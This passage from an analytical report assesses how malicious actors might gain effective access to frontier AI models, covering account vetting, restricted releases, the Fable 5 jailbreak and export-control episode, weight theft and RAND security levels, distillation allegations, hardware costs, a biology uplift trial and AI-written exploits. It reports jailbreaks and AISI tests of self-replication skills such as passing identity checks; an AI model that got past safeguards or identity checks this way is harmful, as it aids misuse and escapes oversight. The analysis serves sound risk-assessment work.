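Some accounts also face fewer restrictions than others. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra refuses a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. An actor might avoid that flag by using a new false identity or by stealing the account of someone with a good record. In 2025 Anthropic described letting some users reach models without the filters it applies to everyone else. A stolen account with that access could be worth far more than an ordinary one.

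Checking identity outside the conversation matters because models are bad at identifying who is speaking. In the terrorism benchmark, claiming a harmless purpose, without proof, more than doubled compliance. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. A company that has confirmed a customer's employer and job does not have to rely on the model to assess who the customer is.

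Klempner proposes giving the most capable tools only to people whose identity has been verified to some degree. He argues that this would deter attackers even if the checks were imperfect, because people behave differently when they think somebody can identify them. The checks would also make bans harder to evade, since a new account would require a new identity. They would do much less against stolen accounts, because the real owners have already passed the checks.

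AI could also weaken the checks. AISI counts passing a financial company's identity checks among the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet, and tests for such skills with simplified tasks. Models did best on the early stages, which include obtaining money and computing power. A model that can help with a bank's identity check can probably help with an AI company's, though success on a simplified task doesn't show that it would get past a real check.

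### Restricting the strongest models

A company can also withhold its strongest model from the public. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners for defensive work, and did the same with Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing, a programme for vetted organisations that protect important software. Anthropic quotes AISI's judgement that Mythos 5 could attack small company networks with weak security once inside.

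Restricting access to approved organisations brings $p_{\text{account}}$ close to zero for most malicious actors, so the quality of the model's refusals hardly matters for them. The remaining danger is concentrated in the few approved accounts. If a company approves 50 organisations and each gives 100 employees access, an intruder has to deceive, bribe or steal from one of 5,000 people rather than sign up anonymously. But one success could give the intruder a model with some of its safeguards removed. How well the restriction works therefore depends on the security of organisations that the AI company does not run.

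On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of the same model with stronger filters. Klempner reports that within two days it had answered a researcher's requests about explosives and dangerous chemistry. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026) says that the US Commerce Department imposed export controls after Amazon researchers found a way past the model's safeguards. The government demanded that Anthropic stop providing the model to foreign nationals, and Anthropic took it offline within days of its release.

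These failures may be consistent with the earlier finding that no tester had a universal jailbreak. According to Klempner, Anthropic implied that the government had acted over one specific method. A narrow jailbreak can unblock a few requests on a subject while the rest stay blocked. Anthropic also points out that some jailbreaks unblock only minor misbehaviour, while others make a model much more dangerous. But the episode shows that more than a thousand hours of testing can miss a weakness that outsiders find within days.

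The suspension ended access for everybody who used Fable 5, including any malicious users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes safeguards the company added before bringing the model back. ThreatCluster reports that a new filter blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the method Amazon's researchers found. That figure covers only one known method, so it is weak evidence of how well the model would withstand new ones.

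Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Quartz (2026) lists its four criteria: how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, how easily somebody could turn it into an attack and how easily others could discover it. The last two are directly relevant to the access share. A jailbreak that unlocks everything but takes a specialist a month to rediscover could give access to fewer people than a narrower one that anybody could find by accident.

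OpenAI has taken a more open approach and released GPT-6 Astra broadly. It did so despite judging that the model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. To limit Astra's use for hacking, OpenAI relies on refusals, filters and stricter treatment of risky accounts. Only a small group of testers gets the model's full hacking abilities, and OpenAI plans to widen access through Daybreak, its cyber defence initiative. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* had earlier described a plan to let only known groups use the latest models for security work.

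To use Mythos 5, a malicious actor has to get into a vetted organisation, whereas anyone with an ordinary Astra account can try to get past its safeguards. Astra's approach gives many more honest people a strong model, but it also makes preventing misuse depend much more on refusal rates and detection times, which companies have only begun to publish.

Restricting access to a model may help most by gaining time. Halstead and Righetti asked their survey respondents about giving vetted defenders an unrestricted model four months before releasing its weights to everyone. The median expert and the median forecaster both expected this to be less risky than immediate release, but several respondents doubted that four months would be long enough for defenders to act. Later events give some support to that doubt. Less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, anyone could download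 GLM-5.3, which built almost as many complete browser exploits as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests.

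## Stolen weights and copied capabilities

Vetting customers protects a closed model only while its weights stay on machines the developer controls. People also speak of "stealing a model" when nobody has copied the weights, but the taker then gains something quite different.

### Four ways to take a model

An intruder or an employee can steal a model's weights by copying the file that contains them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that the thief can use and fine-tune the model immediately, without doing any research. The thief also avoids the cost of training, reportedly $78 million for GPT-4 (RAND, *Securing AI Model Weights*, 2024), but still needs computers to run the model.

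A leak happens when a developer shares weights in confidence with researchers or customers and one of them passes the file on. Whoever receives it gets the same thing a thief would, but the developer's own security can't prevent the leak because the developer has already handed the file over.

Trade secrets are the techniques used to build a model. A thief with the chips, data and engineers to train models can use them to improve every later model. Between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so someone who stole a year's worth of secrets might need only about a third of the computing they would otherwise need. A terrorist group that cannot train a large model would gain little from the secrets, although it could sell them to someone who can.

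Distillation means collecting a model's answers and training another model on them, without taking the original model's weights or the developer's secrets. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms of service, and the resulting model differs from the original in its strengths and weaknesses.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

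RAND's 2024 study is the usual reference on protecting weights. It introduced the five-step scale of attackers that Halstead and Righetti used and, for each class of attacker, defines a security level (SL) intended to stop it.

| Attacker | Resources for one operation | Level meant to stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| Professional hackers working alone | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
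| Criminal gangs, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but already has access | SL3 |
| Leading state hacking groups | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 |
| The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security officials and staff of AI companies, and listed 38 methods of stealing model weights in nine categories. The methods range from exploiting software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. The experts rated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker against an average technology company with basic security. Eight methods were probably feasible only for states. A company that tested its security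 only against criminal techniques could therefore pass and still be vulnerable to an attack by a state.

The levels are cumulative. SL2 mostly means applying good ordinary practice everywhere, and it does not cover insider threats. At SL3, the company sharply limits who can reach the weights, assumes that an attacker may already be inside, and adds a second independent layer of protection. SL4 requires four such layers and SL5 requires eight. At SL5, all weights except the copies serving customers are kept on a network with no outside connection.

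Experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a leading state. The levels are based on expert judgement, and nobody has tested them against the attackers in the table.

Large models are somewhat harder to steal. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, such as Kimi K3, takes up about 2.8 terabytes if each parameter needs one byte. SL4 includes hardware that limits how fast data can leave the system storing the weights. At 10 gigabytes a day, copying the file out would take 280 days. RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits work and whether legitimate users could tolerate them. The limits would not stop someone from revealing a trade secret in conversation, or prevent distillation, which uses the answers the company sells.

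RAND's ratings apply to a single operation, but a determined attacker can try repeatedly. RAND thinks the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, though they have many targets besides AI companies.

### How secure developers are now

In 2024 RAND judged that no one could yet achieve SL5. It did not think standard products and practices could protect any internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Developers have had more than two years to improve since then, but outsiders have little information about whether they have. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that companies' current security levels were "not publicly stated anywhere" and that she could only estimate them. She also said that some weights were still on researchers' own laptops, although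 she expected developers to keep them increasingly within data centres.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers might already have many of the measures in the two lowest levels. They think a company could reach SL3 and keep a recognisable structure. Reaching SL4 or SL5 would probably change how the whole organisation works and might require government help. Their levels are for protecting trade secrets, but each one includes the corresponding measures for weights.

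SL5 was still at the planning stage in mid-2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), first issued in March, sets out 43 controls and aims for protection against states by 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff because those take years to arrange. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national effort to reach SL5. Both documents support the view that the strongest states could still steal weights from at least some leading developers if they made it a priority. It is much less clear whether a criminal gang could.

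Attackers have also changed. RAND described them by their human experts and budgets, before AI models could break into a simulated company network for a few hundred dollars. Nevo warns that AI will increasingly strengthen attackers with fewer resources. A gang of ten with a good hacking model may now be able to do more than RAND's third row implies. Defenders have the same models, so the net effect on security is uncertain.

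### Confirmed leaks, and what silence proves

The clearest public case of leaked weights is Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta offered the model's weights to approved researchers, and within about a week anyone could download a copy. RAND counts this as an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time. RAND calls a second case arguable. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak of a model that reportedly came close to GPT-4. An employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Neither leak required breaking into the developer's systems.

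No theft of a closed frontier model's weights has been publicly confirmed. Bengio and colleagues knew of none as of December 2025, and the US government's detailed accusations against Chinese companies in 2026 concern distillation. RAND's examples of earlier thefts of other secrets include Operation Aurora, which compromised trade secrets at Google and other American companies, and the theft of Microsoft source code by the group Lapsus$.

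How reassuring the silence is depends on how likely the public would be to hear of a theft. Let *p* be the probability, before considering the silence, that a theft has happened, and *d* the probability that a theft would have become public by now. Then

$$P(\text{theft}\mid\text{silence})=\frac{p\,(1-d)}{1-p\,d}$$

Suppose *p*, the probability of a theft before considering whether one has been reported, is 30%. The absence of a public report lowers that probability to about 4% if nine in ten thefts become public, but only to about 28% if one in ten does.

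For states, *d* is probably low. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Long-running intrusions usually go undetected for years, and outsiders see few signs when a state runs a stolen model on its own machines. A company that discovers a theft may also keep quiet about it.

A stolen model that thousands of people can download is hard to miss, so the lack of public reports is good evidence that no one has openly published a stolen frontier model, though only weak evidence that no state has one. Openly published copies affect the share of malicious actors with access far more than a copy held by a state.

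### From one thief to everyone

A state that steals weights and keeps them adds one actor to those with access. If it publishes them, or loses control of them, it adds everyone who can run the model. Take 1,000 malicious actors, 400 of whom could run the stolen model, and suppose there is a 5% chance that the state's copy becomes public. The expected number who gain access is

$$0.95\times 1+0.05\times 400\approx 21$$

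and 20 of those 21 come from the unlikely case. An estimate of access after a theft therefore depends mostly on how well the thief guards the copy, although the state alone could account for much of the damage.

States do lose such things. The NSA lost hacking tools that the Shadow Brokers then published. Two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, used the leaked code, and WannaCry alone infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, according to RAND. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya, so the most destructive users of a tool that anyone could download were other states. In the invented example, the harm could likewise come from two or three of the 400.

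A stolen frontier model would differ from the leaked code in several ways, some making it more dangerous and some less. Microsoft had released a fix in March 2017, before the leak, and every computer that installed it was safe from that piece of code. Leaked weights would be worse in this respect, because no software update can disable a stolen model, and attackers could keep using it to find new flaws after the old ones are fixed.

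On the other hand, the NSA's code was small, ran on ordinary computers and did one thing reliably. A frontier model needs expensive hardware, and its user has to guide it through a long task that it may fail. So fewer people could use a leaked model, and they would need more time.

The most important difference may be that criminals had no public equivalent of the NSA's code, whereas they can already download open-weight models only a few months behind a stolen frontier model. If open models trail by five months and a thief publishes the weights on the day of a model's release, downloaders get its abilities five months early. If the weights leak six months after release, they gain almost nothing. The head start would be longer for an ability that open models are slow to match, so a theft matters most just after a large jump at the frontier. Even five months can be enough time for a serious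 attack, since WannaCry appeared about four weeks after the NSA code leaked.

### The distillation allegations

American companies have accused Chinese developers, several of which publish their weights, of distilling American models on a very large scale. OpenAI said in January 2025 that DeepSeek may have used its data without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of an even larger campaign, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.

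WYSU (2026) reports that the US government first took up the complaint in April, when Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, accused entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation. On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists the agencies' allegations against each.

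| Company | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | What the US agencies allege |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025, for its Kimi models |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Extraction of step-by-step reasoning and data for further training |
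| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025, for its Qwen models |
| StepFun | – | Extraction of reasoning and coding ability in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.ai | – | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

Anthropic says it traced the three campaigns it described in February through IP addresses, request metadata and clues in the infrastructure the accounts used. It says that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms, and that the metadata from the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and has long argued for restricting their access to chips, which is a reason to want independent confirmation. The agencies' advisory provides some, though it is unclear how much of its evidence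 came from the American developers.

Such campaigns are hard to spot because each account may send no more requests than a busy programmer would. Alibaba's alleged campaign ran for 45 days through almost 25,000 accounts, or roughly 26 exchanges per account per day if all were active throughout. Anthropic says it looks for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of similar requests aimed at the same narrow skill.

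DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied publicly when TechInformed covered the February accusations, and none of the six accused companies responded to requests for comment on the September advisory. The Chinese embassy called the April memo "pure slander", PC Gamer reported, and dismissed the advisory as an attack on China's AI development. The agencies wrote only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

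Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with companies, responded to claims about Kimi K3 on 21 July, saying that the model's gains came from original design work and not from copying existing models. 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, reports that he credited, among other things, a new training method that gets as much out of 20 trillion tokens as earlier methods got out of 40 trillion. Kratsios nevertheless accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build K3. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers objected to the lack of evidence.

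What counts as wrongdoing is also disputed. Fortune (2026) noted that illicit distillation is hard to separate from standard industry practice. Music publishers are suing Anthropic itself for training Claude on song lyrics, which Anthropic argues was fair use. For estimating access, the legal question matters less than how much ability the distilled models gained.

### How much ability distillation transfers

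The American agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, in a passage of the advisory that CyberScoop quotes. Anthropic likewise says that these companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on what they extracted. Counts of exchanges can't establish either causal claim. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without the collected answers and compare the results.

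If Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total 6.8 billion tokens, or about 0.03% of the 20 trillion in Huang's example. Even at 50,000 tokens each, they would be less than 1%. A model can't get most of its general knowledge from so little text. Anthropic released Fable only 37 days before K3 came out and took it offline for part of that time, so unless Moonshot had earlier access, Fable's answers could have entered only the last stage of K3's training.

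A small amount of data at that stage can still have a large effect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that cheap techniques applied after the main training can greatly improve a model's capabilities. According to Anthropic, the campaigns concentrated on coding, tool use and long tasks, which are skills a model can improve by imitating good examples. Anthropic also reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, so MiniMax apparently found the answers valuable.

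Other evidence is suggestive at best. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of answers. That suggests its training data contained text written by Claude, but such text is also widespread on the internet, and K3's use of the name doesn't show how much capability it gained from Claude. Dean Ball, a critic of open-weight models, works for Moonshot's competitor OpenAI and had little reason to flatter Moonshot, but he acknowledged that distillation could not account for K3's performance, 李 reports.

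DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost is weak evidence too. The agencies say the figure leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation, but it also leaves out earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put DeepSeek's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. The figure would therefore be misleadingly low even if DeepSeek had never collected any answers from Claude.

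K3's weakness at building exploits fits the idea that a distilled model misses whatever the original's filters block. If that were the full explanation, filters would protect against distillation as well as direct misuse. But Z.ai is also accused of distilling American models, and its GLM-5.3 was nearly as good at building browser exploits as Mythos Preview, which the public could never use. Z.ai may have trained that skill itself. Harmless lessons in coding and planning may also have carried over to hacking, since poor planning and tool use limited gpt-oss in OpenAI's tests.

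Malicious actors benefit from distillation mainly when the distilling company publishes its model's weights. Anyone who downloads those weights is already counted as having access by download, so counting them again under distillation would inflate the total. Distillation may still give them access sooner. For example, if open models trail the frontier by five months with distillation and would trail by eight without it, stopping it would delay access by three months, but nobody knows the real difference.

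Distillation would be difficult to stop. The agencies suggest that developers quietly give suspected distillers slightly altered answers, but The Next Web objects that customers wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing it. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that the government's plans will worry China's AI companies much.

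## What turns access into usable capability

An actor who downloads, steals or distills a model has a very large file. To use it in an attack, they also need computers that can run it, money for the tokens it uses, and enough skill to direct it and notice its mistakes. Almost anyone can obtain the file, but far fewer people meet these other requirements, so nominal access overstates effective access. People must also perform the steps of an attack that the model can't, and those steps affect *s*, the fraction of actors who could carry out the attack with the model's help.

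### The memory a leading model needs

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the memory of the chips that run it, usually graphics processors (GPUs). GLM-5.3 has about 743 billion weights. The guide *GLM-5.3*, from the makers of the model-running program vLLM, recommends a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 data-centre GPUs, which have 141 GB of memory each. The model uses only 39 billion weights for each token, which reduces the computation needed. But it uses different weights for different tokens, so all 743 billion have to be in memory.

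| Model | Parameters | Size of the weights | Hardware that can hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.78 trillion | 1.56 TB | At least eight of the largest data-centre GPUs |
| GLM-5.3 | 743 billion | About 740 GB | One server with eight H200s |
| GLM-5.3, compressed | 743 billion | About 465 GB | One server with newer Nvidia GPUs |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 321 billion | About 330 GB | Three or more H200s |

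The smallest of these, described in vLLM's *GLM-5.3-Flash*, is still ten times too big for the best gaming GPU, which has 32 GB.

In a September 2026 report covered by Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla describes Kimi K3 as open but not runnable by most people who have it, and lists a configuration of 64 or more chips. That configuration seems meant for serving many users at once. vLLM's minimum for the model is eight GPUs, and AMD describes spreading it across eight of its own.

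Limited hardware also means a weaker model. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best open-weight model trailed the closed leader by three points, the best that fits on a single server by 10, and the best that fits on a single GPU by 23. Published estimates that open models lag closed ones by about four months apply when someone else hosts the largest open model, so an actor who runs everything at home is further behind.

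### Renting a server or paying a host

Most actors can rent the hardware instead of buying it. *NVIDIA H200 GPU Price (October 2026)* (2026), by the GPU rental company Jarvislabs, lists the company's own price for one H200 as $4.59 an hour. It lists the price at the largest cloud companies, which rent H200s only in servers of eight, as about $10 per GPU. A full server therefore costs between $37 and $80 an hour. In July, Hyperbolic's *How Much Does an NVIDIA H200 Cost in 2026?* (2026) found prices of about $50 at two large providers.

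On RAND's scale, a hobbyist hacker has $1,000, which buys 20 hours of hardware time at $50 an hour. A professional working alone has $10,000, enough for just over eight days of continuous use, and a criminal group has $1 million, enough for more than two years. The cost of hardware is therefore unlikely to stop an organised group, though it limits how long a hobbyist can keep a large model running.

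Finding an available server can be harder than paying for one. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared renting a cluster of servers in the spring of 2026 to "trying to buy drugs". Renting a single server should be easier, but Jarvislabs warns that "available" on a price list often means a waiting list. Governments can also restrict rentals. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the US Commerce Department has tightened its rules on data centres that lend computing power to Chinese entities. Such rules target companies that train large models, and a criminal who rents one server for a week would be much harder to detect.

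Paying a hosting company by the token is usually cheaper, because many customers share each server. Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* notes that almost any cloud provider can sell access to an open-weight model, which drives prices down. DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for its V4 Flash model, and the cheapest other host charged $0.18. But the host can read and filter requests, so a malicious actor who wants privacy has to pay more.

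### Cost per task

Artificial Analysis also measures each model's average cost per task in its tests. Hindustan Times reports that in July 2026 this was $0.04 for DeepSeek's most capable model, $0.95 for Kimi K3 and $2.75 for Anthropic's Fable. A budget of $1,000 would pay for 25,000 tasks with DeepSeek's model, about 1,050 with Kimi K3 and about 360 with Fable. An attack could use many more tokens than these ordinary test tasks, but AISI also found open models much cheaper in its hacking tests.

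The price of any fixed level of AI ability is falling fast. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collected current and historical prices for running benchmarks and found that the cost of achieving a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* cites a slower decline from Mozilla, with the price of GPT-4-like performance falling from $20 per million tokens three years ago to $0.40 now. That is a 50-fold fall, or about 3.7-fold a year. The two estimates measure different things, because the cost of running a benchmark depends on how many tokens a model needs as well as the price per token.

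If the cost of hacking fell at the faster rate, a Firefox exploit like those that GLM-5.3 built for about $1,000 each would cost $100 to $200 a year later. Nobody has shown that it falls that fast. *The Price of Progress* also attributes much of the recent progress on difficult benchmarks to the use of more expensive models. Money may therefore still constrain actors who want the newest abilities long after older ones have become affordable.

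### When frontier ability reaches a home computer

When someone runs a model on a home computer, no hosting company can read the requests, and there is no rental payment to trace. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that one top gaming GPU, costing less than $2,500, could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. It listed no newer estimate in late November 2026.

In Epoch's data, Qwen3 30B, a small model that Alibaba released in July 2025, scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point more than OpenAI's o1 had scored almost eight months earlier. But it scored four points lower than o1 on a test of graduate science questions. Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so these models may take somewhat longer to catch up in real use.

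An expensive laptop can hold a larger model in memory than a gaming GPU can. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open-weight model that fits on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory. The best model's score on the same index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, although the laptop's memory did not change. The 2026 model fits only when heavily compressed, which can make a model less capable.

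Large models that work as agents, taking long series of actions with software tools, may take longer to shrink. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, forecasts that a model running on one gaming GPU will match GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 was three to six months behind the closed frontier on general tests, so the total delay would be 21 to 24 months, about twice the upper end of Epoch's range. This is one practitioner's guess, but it concerns the kind of model an attacker would want, whereas Epoch's comparison relied mostly on question-and-answer tests.

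### What novices did with a model in the laboratory

Skill is harder to measure than the cost of hardware. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

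The participants attempted five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three tasks covered the core steps of growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Nobody gave the participants instructions or told them which materials to use, and they could try each task as often as they liked.

Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%), so the difference means little. The AI group did better at four of the five individual tasks. Its clearest advantage was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and did so about six days earlier. Even that difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

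Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes 1, which would mean no effect. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance. However, the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked, which suggests that AI helped people get started and get further, even if they rarely finished.

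The participants had trouble getting correct help and recognising mistakes. The AI group placed its first orders sooner but was no more likely to order the right things, because the models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials. People who used the models more were not more successful at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the weeks, the AI group became less confident that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

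Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that OpenAI's o3, one of the models available, had outscored 94% of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The experts who wrote that test knew which details to put in each question. A novice with a failed experiment may not, so the score doesn't show that a novice could get the help o3 is able to give.

### How far the trial's result carries

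Every participant in the AI group had free use of the models with the filters off, which is the kind of access that malicious actors want. The trial therefore measured how much this access helps a novice, separately from how many people have it. The result is evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models could make a novice many times more capable in a laboratory. For a typical task, the interval makes an improvement of more than 2.6-fold unlikely.

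The trial is much weaker evidence that the models made no difference. Experts and trained forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. Far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence.

The result also can't be applied directly to newer models. Some of the failures came from incorrect sequences, and Hong and colleagues note that more specialised AI systems already make fewer such errors. Better models would not improve anyone's manual skill, but they could remove some of the obstacles the participants met. The participants also had only four hours of training in using AI and couldn't study outside the sessions, whereas a determined attacker could take as much time as they wanted.

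The trial also excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, so it did not measure how much AI helps skilled users. A trained biologist can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. Transformer reports that in tests, recent Google and Anthropic models generally helped experts work faster but confused novices. Most of the biosecurity experts it interviewed were more worried about sophisticated actors than about beginners.

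In other ways, the trial probably overstates what AI-assisted novices can do. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and let people do the tasks separately. A real attacker would have to obtain everything, join the steps and avoid getting caught.

### The case that access isn't the bottleneck

The sceptics' argument is easiest to see in the calculation of able attackers. Let $s_0$ be the fraction of willing actors who could carry out an attack without AI, and $s_1$ the fraction who could do so with it. The number of able attackers that access adds is then

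$$N \times w \times a \times (s_1-s_0)$$

If actors fail because they lack hands-on skill or materials that a model can't supply, $s_1$ is almost equal to $s_0$. The total is then close to zero whether 1% or 100% of actors have access, and companies could put a lot of effort into refusals, filters and security but prevent hardly any attacks.

History gives the argument some support. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biology and related subjects, Transformer reports, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University says that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen such attacks in total, and that this makes it hard to know whether knowledge is the barrier. The cult Aum Shinrikyo had enough expertise to make the nerve agent sarin, but its 1995 attack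 on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people, far fewer than it might have, because the group released the sarin poorly.

The trial is consistent with this. If its statistical model is right about the core sequence, AI makes novices 1.32 times as likely to complete it, so of 1,000 novices given the same laboratory, about 87 would finish with AI and 66 without. The uncertainty ranges from 20 fewer people finishing with AI to almost 90 more. The sequence is a harmless exercise, and completing it is much easier than making a weapon.

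But the shortage of attacks by biologists is weaker evidence than it looks, because it may only show that very few people want to commit one. If one person in a million does, 100,000 trained biologists would probably include no such person, but a country of 300 million would have about 300 people with the motive and without the skill. We would then expect years without an attack by a biologist, even though AI that supplied the skill would be very dangerous. Amodei has expressed roughly this worry about malicious but otherwise average people. The danger depends on AI supplying enough of the skill, which the models in the trial did not do.

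Materials may also be a weaker barrier than the sceptics assume. Companies that make DNA to order can check orders against lists of dangerous sequences, but when Transformer's article appeared in February 2026, no US law required them to. Anthropic had tested its models, and none could reliably design DNA that both worked and evaded such checks. The barrier therefore depends partly on companies choosing to check and partly on the limits of current models. The sceptics' argument is a good reason to make the checks compulsory, since they would work against people whether or not they used a model, and whichever model they used.

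Jake Williams, a former US defence department analyst, makes a similar argument about hacking. According to GMI Cloud, he thinks malicious actors already have tools comparable to GLM-5.3 and that open weights mainly take control away from vendors. This is plausible for states and the best criminal groups, but less so for the million or so hobbyists in Halstead and Righetti's survey, few of whom could build a browser exploit themselves.

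### How much of the skill agents now supply

The reply to the sceptics is that an agent can do the work itself, so its user needs less skill than someone who only receives advice. This is most likely in hacking, because an agent can carry out most of the steps on a computer.

AI models quickly became better at writing exploits in 2026. In March, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks and written an exploit for one, though the exploit worked only in a test setting. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* then examined flaws that have a fix many users have not yet installed. Working on its own, Mythos Preview turned eight of 18 Firefox fixes into working exploits. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, without access to the source code. Anthropic concludes that the old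 bottleneck in this work has largely disappeared.

Mythos Preview was never public, but GLM-5.3 is, and in Anthropic's test its smaller version produced a working exploit with only 20 minutes of human attention. In *a year to fix security*, jyn goes further, claiming that anyone with "a bit of savings" can run GLM-5.3-Flash day and night, with almost no human involvement in the attacks. Renting three H200s at Jarvislabs' price would cost about $10,000 a month, which is more than a bit of savings for most people. A hosting company that charges by the token could be much cheaper.

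The human involvement is harder to assess. In these experiments, specialists chose the targets, set up the tools and could tell a real exploit from a false one. The results show that an expert now needs far less time for each exploit, but not how many novices could produce one with the same models, because nobody gave the models to a random group of beginners and counted how many succeeded, as Hong and colleagues did in the laboratory.

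Reports from outside the tests add a little evidence. Security consultant Jason Baker told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2 for hacking (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). In August, Axios reported that researchers at the security firm Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The forum discussions show interest and the Taiwan case shows real use, but neither shows how skilled the people were beforehand. The lone hacker who used two closed models against at least 14 companies is a better example of one person doing the work of several, but may already have been an expert.

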